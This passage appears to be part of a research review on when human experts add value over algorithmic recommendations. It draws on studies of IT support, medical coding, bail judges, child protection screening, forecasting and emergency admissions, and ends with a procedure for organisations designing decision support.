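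The veterans in IT support also talked about responsibility, so the two studies suggest a similar explanation. Neither study varied how much responsibility people had, but an experiment could. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) varied accountability by changing only what information a human resources specialist had when evaluating workers, who received recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. Repeating this experiment with junior and senior staff could show whether being judged for relying on AI makes veterans more reluctant to follow it.

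### Why only the advice can be random

| | IT support | Medical coding |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of experience | Years in IT | Years in the job; later also volume of the task |
| Who got the advice | Everyone, for half their tickets, in random order | 80 coders chosen with management's help |
| Difficulty of cases | Harder tickets for senior staff | Randomly assigned charts |
| Main outcome | Share of tickets resolved | Minutes per chart |

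A company can vary whether workers have access to a tool, but it can't randomly assign them ten years of experience. The closest substitute is to give them some of the knowledge that experience brings, as Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal did in a 2020 experiment that Allen and Choudhury describe. Novices used an algorithm to search for earlier inventions relevant to a patent, and only those with access to the knowledge of expert patent examiners could make good use of its advice. This supports the claim that domain knowledge helps people use a tool, but the experiment leaves out the habits and responsibilities that also come with a long career.

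The coding study did not assign the tool at random. Many coders left the company soon after joining, so the researchers gave the tool to people who seemed likely to stay. Senior coders made up 34% of the tool group and 14% of the others. Comparing changes over time removes lasting differences between the groups, but not the effect of another event that slowed only one group. As a check, Wang examined types of coding for which the tool gave no help. On those charts, senior coders in the tool group slowed by an estimated 7.8 minutes relative to senior coders without the tool, with a standard error of 4.9. The change was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that something besides the tool had slowed them.

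### Who stays and who gets the hard cases

People who stay in a job for ten years may differ from those who leave. Suppose 50 of 100 recruits are cautious and gain nothing from a tool, while the other 50 adopt it readily and gain 20 points, so the average gain is 10. If 40 of the cautious recruits and 10 of the others are still there a decade later, their average gain is 4. The benefit of the tool appears to fall with experience, although nobody has become more averse to it. If cautious people were more likely to leave, the benefit would appear to rise instead.

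Differences in the work can also distort the comparison between experience levels. The coding company assigned charts at random, so its senior coders didn't get harder ones. In the IT experiment, staff at each of three levels received tickets from a separate pool. The tool was about equally accurate for all three pools, and the experiment compared each worker's results using the tool with the same worker's results by hand. Harder tickets could therefore create a false pattern only if they changed how much the tool helped.

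To rule that out, Allen and Choudhury repeated the analysis with only the middle level, about 43 workers with three to ten years of experience, and again found a rise and then a fall. But some people had reached the top level by their seventh year, so those still at the middle level after nine or ten years may include some whom managers had passed over for promotion, which could partly explain the fall. Allen and Choudhury consider this explanation unlikely because promotion depended overwhelmingly on tenure.

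The veterans in this experiment had at most 15 years of experience, and all the workers were between 23 and 35 years old, so the curve may look different for people with 25 years in a profession. The experiment lasted only four hours, too short for workers to learn much about when to trust the tool. The coding study followed people for four months after the tool arrived, and junior coders kept their advantage throughout.

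*Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, by Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine, used 139,045 observations from a gig-work platform to study how shoppers' past experience and the complexity of their orders affect what they gain from a "wayfinding" tool. The tool reduced the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of refund rates by about 5% but did not significantly change the gap in picking times. The smaller gap in refund rates doesn't necessarily mean that newcomers caught up with veterans, because some newcomers make fewer mistakes than some veterans.

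## Overrides in courts, child protection and supply chains

The IT support experiment gave workers little chance to gain from an override. Courts, child protection agencies and companies keep records of overrides made during ordinary work, where people more often know things the model doesn't.

These records can show that people had private information, even if nobody asked them what they knew. Suppose a planner changes 200 of the software's 1,000 forecasts. The company can later compare both versions of those 200 forecasts with actual sales. If the planner's versions are more accurate, by more than luck can explain, the planner knew something that the software didn't use. It may have been private information, such as news of a promotion, or a pattern in the sales data that the software missed.

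Overrides that reduce accuracy are harder to interpret. In the earlier notation, a planner who replaces the software's forecast with their own changes the mean squared error from var(S) to var(e). If var(e) is larger, accuracy falls even though the planner knew something useful. The planner may also have wanted something other than accuracy, such as never running out of stock.

### The selective labels problem

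A company can score both the model's sales forecast and the employee's, because it sees how much of a product sells whichever forecast it uses. Courts usually can't make this comparison, because bail judges decide which defendants go free before trial and the court learns only how the released ones behave. This is called the selective labels problem, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

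Suppose a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of 100 defendants, including 70 of the same people. The judge releases 10 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 2 of them miss a court date or commit a crime. The judge also detains 10 people whom the algorithm would have released. Nobody can observe how many of these 10 would have done the same, because they were in jail. If 4 would have, the judge's choices prevented two cases of misconduct on balance. If only 1 would have, they caused one additional case.

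Researchers who want to know whether judges have private information can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score, because that assumes judges have none. If a judge detained someone because the file mentioned a threat to a witness, that person was probably more dangerous than the score implied.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points-based algorithm recommended release or detention in each case. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so accuracy was a fair standard for judging their decisions.

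A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is risky may still override it to release more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The court assigned cases more or less at random among the judges on a shift, so the judges' defendants were about equally risky on average. No judge released everyone, so the researchers had to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate of 14.7%.

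They then repeated the calculation for defendants below each cut-off on the risk score. For the 84.5% whom the algorithm would release, the estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%. A judge who releases the same share of defendants, and has a misconduct rate of 16% among them, therefore does 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

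By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The table shows how both results change with the method and the definition of misconduct.

| Analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
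|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |

In every version, most judges did worse than the algorithm. The comparison with random release is much less stable, because it depends heavily on an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. The rate was 15.9% among the defendants judges released, so the 17% they detained would have had a rate of only about 9%. But the margin of error on that 9% is about 12 points, so the detained defendants may have been the riskier group.

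The share of judges who did better is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 6 points, so the true figure could be close to zero or as high as a fifth. But the differences between judges were at least partly consistent over time. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for chance variation.

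### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues labelled judges "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% probability that they did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. Some of the high-skill judges probably did worse than the algorithm too. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. The researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to compare the groups, so luck may have exaggerated the difference.

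Experience did not predict whether a judge was high-skill or low-skill, but the test was very weak. Judges with above-median experience were 0.7 percentage points more likely to be high-skill, with a standard error of 11.9, so the data are consistent with experience raising or lowering that chance by more than 20 points. Judges with a background in police work were 25 points less likely to be high-skill, the only significant difference by background. With so many characteristics tested, one could easily reach significance by chance, and the police difference was no longer significant when the analysis included all the other characteristics. High-skill and low-skill judges did not differ significantly in how often they overrode the algorithm.

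There is better evidence that high-skill and low-skill judges used different information. Both groups gave similar weight to the facts in the algorithm's formula, such as prior arrests. The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts. Such a model copies the judges' habits but leaves out their inconsistencies and anything else they noticed. High-skill judges did better than their imitation, so their departures from habit contained useful information, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so their departures were mostly noise.

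The case files suggest that some of that noise came from how judges responded to out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct. Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release a defendant with such an address, compared with 3 points for high-skill judges. Low-skill judges also seemed to react more to shocking news. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' rate barely changed, though the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.064).

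Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the high-skill ones put more weight than the others on mental health, substance abuse and money, and less on race and gender. The question was about setting cash bail, so the answers may not describe how the judges decided whom to release.

It is still unclear what the high-skill judges knew. Judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, and the researchers had those reports. Yet adding facts such as homelessness and aggravating factors to the imitation model improved its results only slightly. The advantage may come from details the researchers didn't code, or from how judges combined the facts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence suggestive because there were only 62 judges.

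### Overrides for other reasons

A judge may follow an algorithm's recommendation without agreeing with it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may get less of the blame for a crime committed by a released defendant if the algorithm recommended release.

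Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little. The judges presumably had the same private information throughout, so a change in how often people override recommendations is poor evidence of a change in what they know.

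Some overrides reflect prejudice or a different view of what is fair. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resist risk scores, describes earlier research from two states. In Kentucky, judges rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges prevented some of that by departing from it. Many of them may have thought the longer sentences unfair, and scoring them only on how well they predicted reoffending would miss that.

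### Child protection screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. For more than two years, a technical fault made some of these scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have given.

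The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to skip investigating a case in the highest-risk category, but they investigated only 57% of the cases that the fault had wrongly put there, compared with 66% of the whole category.

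The screeners had two other sources of information. They had heard or read about the call, which was private information because the score used only administrative records. They could also look up those records in the county's database, where the entries were correct. The records were public information that the tool had misread, so screeners could correct for the error without special knowledge of the family. The fault typically set counts, such as past contacts with the agency, to zero, so it mattered most for families with long histories.

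Screeners could produce this pattern by always giving the score the same weight, without recognising which scores were wrong. Suppose a screener always gives half the weight to the score and half to the file. If a family's score is too low, their file will look worse than those of other families with that score, so the screener will be more likely to investigate. The practical benefit is the same, but it comes from the extra information in the file rather than from knowing when to distrust the score.

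De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether the screeners did well because they had learned the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) tested this in the same county. It compared 11 senior screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with 16 junior screeners who started afterwards and 49 temporary staff.

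| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in chance of investigation per extra point of displayed score | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Rise in chance of investigation if the displayed score was too low | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.0 |

All figures are in percentage points, after adjustment for the details of the report. The second row leaves out the highest-risk cases. Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior ones, as the laypeople did in the experiment by Logg and colleagues. But all three groups corrected by almost the same amount for scores that were too low. This null result is more informative than the one for bail judges because, if the estimates are roughly independent, the difference in correction between senior and junior screeners is unlikely to be more than about 6 points in either direction. So people could learn to correct the score even if they had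 never done the job without it, at least when the evidence was in a file they could open.

Senior screeners also investigated more families at every score. Cheng and Chouldechova couldn't tell whether that was better, because they had no good measure of which children were in danger. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to senior staff, which could also explain the difference.

De-Arteaga and colleagues have some evidence about the quality of decisions. Among the investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The selective labels problem also limits this evidence, because nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes they never visited.

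Hospital records can help with this problem, because they show a child's injuries whether or not anyone investigated. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used such records in a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate, and could see a similar risk score for about half of the families, chosen at random. The teams had private information in every case, because they heard the current allegation and the score left it out.

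Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21% when the score was available, although the teams investigated about as many families as before and didn't simply investigate more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to facts it left out, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The gains came mainly from complex cases, including those where the workers had said they were unsure. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though no families were assigned to the algorithm alone. They had no data on the workers' characteristics, so they couldn't test whether experienced teams gained more.

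### Planners and shop managers

In forecasting, it is easy to work out when an override helps. Let a be the planner's adjustment and c the correction that was needed, which is actual sales minus the software's forecast. Then

reduction in squared error = c² − (c − a)² = a(2c − a).

An adjustment reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the correction needed. Suppose the software predicts sales of 400 units and a planner raises the forecast to 480. If sales are 470, the error falls from 70 to 10. If sales are 430, the planner was right that the forecast was too low, but the error rises from 30 to 50.

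In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) compared forecast adjustments at four companies with actual outcomes. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often did harm. A planner who has heard that a big customer is leaving will make a large change, while one reacting to random variation in sales will probably make a small one. Large adjustments are therefore more likely to reflect information the model lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

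Upward adjustments were also much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) found a similar difference when planners adjusted an AI system's forecasts. Large upward adjustments were common but mostly inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and more accurate. A large adjustment therefore doesn't by itself show that a planner has good information.

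Some of the advantage of downward adjustments could be an illusion. If a planner lowers a forecast and the shop orders less, it may run out of stock, and sales will then match the low forecast even if customers wanted more.

Profit is harder to compare than forecast accuracy because a company sees only what it earned from the decision it made, but an experiment can provide the missing comparison. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes an experiment in which Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested executives against trained algorithms. In their 2020 paper on the experiment, overrides reduced profit on average but increased it for products in their growth stage. A likely reason is that a growing product has a short sales history, and its past sales understate what it will sell next. Managers have little to add when a product has sold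 steadily for years, because the algorithm already has plenty of data.

At the fashion retailer Zara, Felipe Caro and Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers who received price recommendations during seven clearance sales. According to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* and a companion article, the managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more when they received easy-to-interpret feedback on their revenue. If their overrides had rested mainly on valuable local knowledge, this feedback should have given them little reason to override less. But they might also have followed the tool because they felt watched, and following it more often doesn't necessarily raise revenue.

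Even a manager with good private information may use it badly. *Managerial Insight and Optimal Algorithms* (Flicker, 2025) examines this in the newsvendor problem, where a shop has to order stock before it knows demand. If the shop earns $3 on each unit it sells and loses $1 on each it doesn't, the best order is the quantity that will cover demand 75% of the time. A manager who expects to sell 480 units should therefore order more than 480, but how much more depends on how far off such estimates usually are. In Flicker's method, the manager gives only the estimate, and an algorithm uses past forecasts to work out how likely different levels of demand are and calculate the order. Because estimating demand and choosing the quantity are separate tasks, a bad order doesn't prove that the manager knew nothing about demand. Flicker tested the method in eight experiments, not on companies' records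 of overrides.

### Who overrides well, and how experience fits in

Average results can hide useful overrides. Most bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm, but a few seem to have made better ones. Managers lost money on overrides overall but gained on growing products, and planners' large cuts to forecasts helped more than their small changes. In child protection, human judgment helped most when the score had missed part of the family's history or when the case was complex. Banning all overrides would have prevented many harmful mistakes but also lost these gains.

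The good overrides are easier to link to the kind of case than to the person's experience, partly because few of these studies measured experience. The bail study recorded it but had too few judges to detect even a large effect. Cheng and Chouldechova measured time in the job only roughly, by whether people had worked without the tool. The supply-chain studies mostly sort overrides by product, size or direction, though Franses's study of a pharmaceutical company linked experience to better adjustments.

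An organisation could judge people by their past overrides instead of by years of service, but that takes a lot of data. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most estimates of individual judges' performance too imprecise to be reliable.

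## Designing decision support for users with different experience

An organisation that adopts a model has to decide how freely its staff may depart from its predictions. That depends on whether they know anything useful that the model doesn't, and comparing their accuracy with the model's isn't enough to tell. In the earlier sales example, the newcomer was far less accurate than the software but could still improve its forecasts.

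### Finding out whether people have private information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that compares cases with the same model inputs. Suppose two patients arrive at a hospital with the same pulse, blood pressure and blood test results. Any model that uses only those data must assign both the same risk. A doctor admits one patient and sends the other home. If the admitted patient later needs urgent treatment and the other doesn't, both decisions were right, and swapping them would have made both wrong. If the doctor made the same decision for both patients, or both had the same outcome, a swap wouldn't change the number of errors, so the pair is uninformative.

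Suppose the doctor got seven of eight informative pairs the right way round. We toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and repeat this many times. On average, 1 in 256 of the shuffled sets has fewer errors than the doctor's real decisions, and 8 in 256 have the same number. If we count ties as half, a doctor who knew nothing beyond the model's data would do this well about 2% of the time.

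Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score from 0 to 23, uses nine facts about each patient but leaves out others that a physician might learn by asking, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. A decision to admit counted as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. A decision to send someone home counted as wrong if they died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

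| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught | Others sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians clearly used information that no model could extract from the nine facts recorded about each patient. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, 44 pairs were informative, and the physicians distinguished correctly between the two patients in 42 of them (p < 0.001). Judging only by the share of correct decisions, however, the hospital could replace the physicians with the score.

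The test shows that private information exists, but the amount can still be small. The physicians made 4 errors in the 44 pairs, where tossing a coin would have produced 44 on average. That is 40 fewer errors among 2,000 patients, or 2 percentage points. Some of this difference could also be an artefact, because a hospital gives urgent treatment only to people it has admitted. Alur and colleagues think this matters little, since they also tracked what happened to patients who went home, and a specialist usually decides on the treatment.

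The test covered the physicians as a group. A hospital could run it separately for junior and senior physicians, but comparing the two groups would require a lot of data, since 2,000 patients yielded only 44 informative pairs.

### Finding the cases where people help

Identical cases are rare when a model uses many facts, and no two X-rays are the same. The follow-up papers therefore look for groups of cases within which no available model can predict the outcome much better than chance. Formally, for every model f in some class,

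|covariance of f's prediction and the outcome within the group| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. If an expert's judgment still tracks the outcome within such a group, it adds something. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, so any model's squared error is at least about 0.25. An expert who diagnoses the disease in half of them, and is right 70% of the time, could help reduce it to 0.21.

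In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the bleeding patients into seven groups of this kind, using simple decision trees as the class of models. The physicians' decisions still carried information within the groups, but adding those decisions to the predictions reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 new patients, which was not a significant improvement.

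The groups may be more useful for deciding which patients need a physician's judgment. One rule leaves a single group to physicians and automates the other 86% of decisions. In a hospital where 420 of 1,000 such patients have a bad outcome, this rule would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions but miss about 10 more patients who needed care. It catches 97.4% of the patients who need care, short of the 99% minimum in medical guidelines. A more cautious rule automatically admits the highest-risk 7.6% and leaves the rest to physicians. It produces the same errors as physicians alone, because they already admitted everyone in that group.

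People can also add information when they have no facts the model lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compares three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting collapsed lungs using only X-rays. All eight algorithms flagged the same 148 of 500 images. The radiologists' readings of those images still contained information about which cases were real, although the readings were judged against a vote of five other radiologists, who may share their habits. The published percentages imply that one radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 false alarms but also cleared 17 of the 106 real cases. Letting that radiologist overrule the algorithms would therefore have reduced the total number of errors by only one. It would be better to treat the radiologist's doubt as a reason to lower the estimated probability of a collapsed lung or get another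 reading.

### When to show advice

A model that advises on every case makes people consider its advice even when that advice adds little. In a preregistered experiment with 455 online participants, Wolczynski and colleagues tested an AI that sometimes gave no advice. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Every decision had two good options, and the others were clearly worse.

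One group got advice on all eight decisions. The other group was told that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial, and on two of the middle four decisions the AI displayed only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups got advice that always differed from the participant's first choice. The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option.

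| Perceived expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The two effects differ significantly (p = 0.016 with controls), but the drop among people with lower perceived expertise is not significant by itself. Abstaining seems to have prevented a decline in how often people accepted advice. When people with high perceived expertise had first chosen a bad option, those who always got advice accepted the advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. With the AI that abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 answers, and the decline was not quite significant (p = 0.082).

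Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires confident people. Those people rated their mental burden at 2.1 out of 5 with the abstaining AI, instead of 2.6. But the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-point effect, so most of it remains unexplained.

Another possible cause is irritation with the AI that always gave advice. On two decisions, it recommended switching to the other good option even if the participant had already chosen well. An expert might conclude that such advice isn't worth following. However, the number of disagreements people had with the AI did not predict whether they accepted its advice later.

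In the experiment, the AI withheld advice at random, so the results show how people react when advice is occasionally missing, not when it is missing in cases the model is likely to get wrong. The advice was also always appropriate, so accepting it could never turn a good choice into a bad one. If a model makes mistakes, the same rise in acceptance could lead people to follow more of its bad advice. An organisation would do better to withhold advice where it tends to mislead people, such as on the uncertain X-rays where radiologists did worse with the AI's prediction, and then check both acceptance and accuracy.

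### Who should decide

For each case, a company could let the model decide, let a person decide with the model's help, or let a person decide alone. Testing every possible design would take too long. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated January 2026) offers a way to predict how well an untested design will work.

The researchers first show people the AI's probability, x, in every case and record V(x), the share of correct answers people give at each x. Following the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide the cases where V(x) is below that figure, and a person should decide those where it is above.

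The method predicts people's accuracy with other designs by assuming that it depends only on the probability a message conveys. Suppose the AI shows "likely true" whenever it gives a statement more than a 68% probability of being true, and 81% of those statements are true. People who see "likely true" should then be as accurate as people who see "81%".

Agarwal and colleagues tried this with online participants who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, could not. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgments added information. When it gave 81%, they were right 79% of the time, slightly less often than if they had followed the AI. The best design let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. The researchers then tested five designs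 on new participants.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide and see one of three AI signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
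| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with it | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |

The AI alone was 73.3% accurate. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability in the others added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. The chest X-ray experiment led to a similar recommendation, that radiologists handle most of the cases assigned to them without the AI.

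All five predictions were within 1.6 points, but a joint test rejects an exact match (p = 0.010). People without the AI did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people.

The method is less reliable when people and the AI use the same evidence. In the extreme case, a doctor always reads an image exactly as the AI does. If the AI's actual estimate is 50% and it reports 50%, the doctor is also unsure and will be right half the time. If its actual estimate is 0% or 100% but it still reports 50%, the doctor can see the answer in the image and will always be right. Because the same report can lead to different accuracy, a hospital should directly test a new design for reading X-rays. Fact-checkers using current models may also have to test new designs directly, because models that search the web share more evidence with people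 than GPT-4o did.

### Whether to tailor the system to seniority

Newcomers and veterans seem to make different mistakes, so a single remedy is unlikely to suit both groups. In the IT support experiment, beginners released tickets they didn't understand, while veterans released tickets they could probably have resolved. Senior medical coders apparently lost time by rereading whole charts.

A company that looks only at a pilot's average results could also miss large effects. In the abstention experiment, the average of the two groups' differences in acceptance, weighted by group size, is about −0.1 points, so a company would conclude that abstaining made no difference. Wolczynski and colleagues recommend analysing pilots by type of user, and suggest giving people a short questionnaire on perceived expertise when they start using a system.

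Their results don't support sorting people by years of service, though. Perceived expertise, but not the accuracy of people's first answers, predicted how they responded to abstention. Among the radiologists, accuracy and, less certainly, calibration predicted who gained from AI, but years of experience did not.

Tailoring may also help little even when people differ. Agarwal and colleagues could predict from early answers and effort which fact-checkers would do better with the AI, but giving these groups different designs barely improved predicted accuracy. This is because people and the AI are about equally accurate near the point where one should take over from the other. Suppose a skilled person is right 75% of the time when the AI's probability is between 69% and 75%, but the common design uses the AI's answer in those cases. Accuracy in that range would then be 0 to 6 percentage points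 lower, or about 3 on average. If a tenth of all cases are in that range, overall accuracy would be 0.3 points lower. The loss could be much larger where skill varies more, as between the beginners and the neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study.

Another option is to build one model that works for people who override it in different ways. Alur, Raghavan and Shah imagine one physician who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure and another who ignores it for patients aged 65 or over. The patients for whom the score's accuracy matters therefore depend on which physician is using it. Alur and colleagues prove that a single model can be nearly the best for both physicians if each decides when to ignore it using simple rules based on recorded facts. The proof doesn't cover overrides based on private information, which are the ones an organisation most wants to keep.

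Experienced people may need different feedback from newcomers. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the fact-checkers' accuracy would rise by 1.7 points if they were not overconfident in their own judgment, but by only 0.1 if they stopped underweighting the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals such as radiologists may instead know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, newcomers need to see their own error rates, while veterans need to see the model's. This is a guess based on two very different experiments, but a company could easily test it.

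Measured performance is a better basis than seniority for tailoring decision support, but it takes time to collect. With yes-or-no decisions, a person needs about 100 overrides before a 60% success rate is distinguishable from luck, which means about 1,000 cases for someone who overrides one recommendation in ten. Until then, designers can use seniority provisionally, for example to decide whose decisions to review first.

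### A procedure for an organisation

Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure. The sequence as a whole is an inference from their results.

1. Record the person's estimate before showing the model's, at least for a random sample of cases. Many of the experiments did this, and the apartment-pricing experiments suggest that it helps people notice unusual cases. Using it as a routine check at work is an inference. The extra time is the main cost, which is why a sample may be enough.

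2. Ask for a reason whenever someone overrides the model. A short list could separate "I know a fact the model lacks" from "the model misread the data" and "I have a different goal", with space for a comment. It also helps to tell people which inputs the model uses and ask for an adjustment for what they alone know, and experiments support both. Researchers have tested whether such records can be analysed, but the claim that writing down reasons improves decisions is an inference. In Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, five college advisers had logged 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 actions, and had written 1,888 comments. Five kinds of action were related to students' later results in ways that the data available to an algorithm couldn't explain. The comments showed what the advisers had taken into account, such as money trouble and personal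 circumstances. But Schechtman and colleagues also prove that records alone can't establish that an action was well targeted.

3. Score the first estimate, the model's prediction and the final decision against the outcome. This is tested, and the swap test can then show whether people's first estimates add anything to the model's data. Where the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, as with bail, the organisation needs an outcome that it can observe either way, or random assignment of cases.

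4. Review the scores by type of case before comparing people. Studies of overrides have found large differences between types of case, but using them to set a company's rules is an inference. Suppose planners log 200 overrides, of which 110 improve the forecast. That is 55%, which could be luck. If 60 of the 80 made because of a promotion helped, but only 50 of the 120 made because the forecast "looked wrong", the company should keep the first kind and question the second. Now suppose veterans and newcomers made 100 overrides each, and promotions prompted 50 of the veterans' and 30 of the newcomers'. With equal success rates for each reason, 58% of the veterans' overrides would help, compared with 52% of the newcomers'. The veterans would be better at hearing about promotions, but no better at judging them.

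5. Try any change on a random part of the work, and report the results separately for each group of users. Randomised comparisons are well tested, and the fact-checking study shows that a company can use earlier data to choose which designs to try.

6. Repeat the scoring whenever the model changes. This is an inference from how quickly the best weight on a person's judgment falls as a model improves. The estimates from the first step make it cheaper, because people gave them without seeing any model's prediction. The company can compare them with a new model's predictions for the same past cases, provided that the new model hasn't already seen the outcomes, and find out before anyone uses it whether its staff still have something to add.
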